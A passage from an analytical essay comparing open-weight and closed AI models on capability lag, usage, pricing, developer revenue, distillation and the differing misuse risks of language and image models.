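The gap grows again after each release. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and it was 93 days behind. The gap is not shrinking steadily towards zero, and the figures exclude closed developers' unreleased models.

Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January, compared with about three in its October 2025 estimate. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, then the best open model, was at the level in hacking that closed models had reached half a year earlier. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight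 to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide to how the models compare in real work.

The lead of the best hosted image generators has not closed either.

### Who uses open models and who gets paid

Open language models now account for a large share of use on some platforms. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. In August 2026, eight of its ten most-used models had open weights, and seven of those were Chinese, according to Mozilla, a non-profit that campaigns for open models (Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). But the Linux Foundation found that developers of closed models received 96 percent of spending on models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025.

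The two figures are almost a year apart, so open models may since have gained a larger share of revenue. OpenRouter also attracts developers who shop around, and its numbers exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. Even so, a model can process a lot of text and earn very little. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive automated tasks, where a low price matters more than the best answer.

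Open models' price advantage varies a lot. In AISI's tests, a hacking task that cost $12.50 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost 28 cents with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Kimi K3 is much closer in price to its rivals. The testing firm Artificial Analysis put its average cost per task at 94 cents, compared with $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8. A very large model is expensive to run even if its weights are free.

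Meanwhile, the closed developers' revenue has grown rapidly. Anthropic's was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. Its quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, which began just as Kimi K3 appeared. Cheap competition could be one reason, but a company that more than doubles its revenue in one quarter is unlikely to do so again in the next.

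The same filing listed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Because of these commitments, Anthropic could not quickly buy fewer chips if free models took its customers, and its losses would grow before it could cut spending. Stability AI signed contracts for more computing than it could afford, and its suppliers later forgave the debt.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that free language models took a third of a closed developer's income and that the developer cut its chip purchases by the same share. If its computing power would otherwise have grown fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did, the loss would set it back by

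−ln(1 − 1/3) ÷ ln 4 ≈ 0.29 years

or about three and a half months. A comparable calculation for images gave less than a week. The route from free weights to a slower frontier is therefore much more plausible in language, though a delay of that size would need losses far greater than any yet visible in Anthropic's accounts.

Low prices may also create enough new demand to offset the loss. After Kimi K3's debut, Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, told his followers that anything that makes models cheaper to use will increase demand for running them. He added that customers run these models in data centres, not on their own devices, so it was a "great time" to sell that service. If he is right, free language models move money from developers of closed models to owners of chips, though some companies are both.

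### Distillation

Open developers can partly catch up by distillation, training their models on a stronger model's answers. Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot clearly did this with Claude, and also clearly did much more. The Decoder raises distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3 did so much worse than American models at building attacks. A model trained this way may do well on the kinds of task it has copied and badly on harder ones.

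If distillation matters a lot, it both helps and limits open models. Moonshot can avoid some of the computing that Anthropic used to find out what works, which leaves Anthropic less time to earn back its investment. But a developer that learns mainly from the leader has nobody to learn from once it catches up. If free models slowed the leaders down, they would also slow the followers who depend on them.

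Axios reports that the US government has considered sanctions against Chinese companies accused of industrial-scale distillation. Sanctions would probably affect image developers less than language-model developers. Image developers can also train on a hosted model's output, but a picture shows only the result, whereas a language model's answer may include the steps that led to it.

### Size, repairs and old copies

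The largest open language models do not fit on home computers. Kimi K3 takes up about 1,560 gigabytes, roughly 140 times as much as the image generator in FLUX 3 Image Klein, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses 64 or more AI chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model overall scored three points below the top, while the best one that fits on a single data-centre chip scored 23 points below. Most people who want the strongest open models must therefore rent them, so they still depend on data centres even though they are not tied to one developer.

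That size might also keep criminals away, as Tse and colleagues suggest when they say that the danger from the largest open models comes mainly from well-funded people. But an attack may not take much money. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 at the developer's own rates. A company that rents out the model could at least notice and stop an attack, whereas no company is involved when someone makes a fake nude at home.

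Harms from language models and image models also develop differently. A hacker with a strong language model still has to find a target, break in and avoid detection, and the target's owner can fix the software in the meantime. A fake nude needs no further steps once the model has generated it, and the victim can't protect herself by installing something on her own computer. The worst case for language models is far more serious, since an attack on a hospital could kill people. But image models caused harm within days of release and have continued to for four years, whereas most of the harm people feared from GPT-2 and its immediate successors has not been documented.

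Old language models also lose much of their value to attackers as defenders repair the flaws those models can find. A lead of several months therefore helps if defenders use it. Delaying a new image model does much less for victims, because an abuser can make a convincing fake of them with a model from 2022 or 2024.
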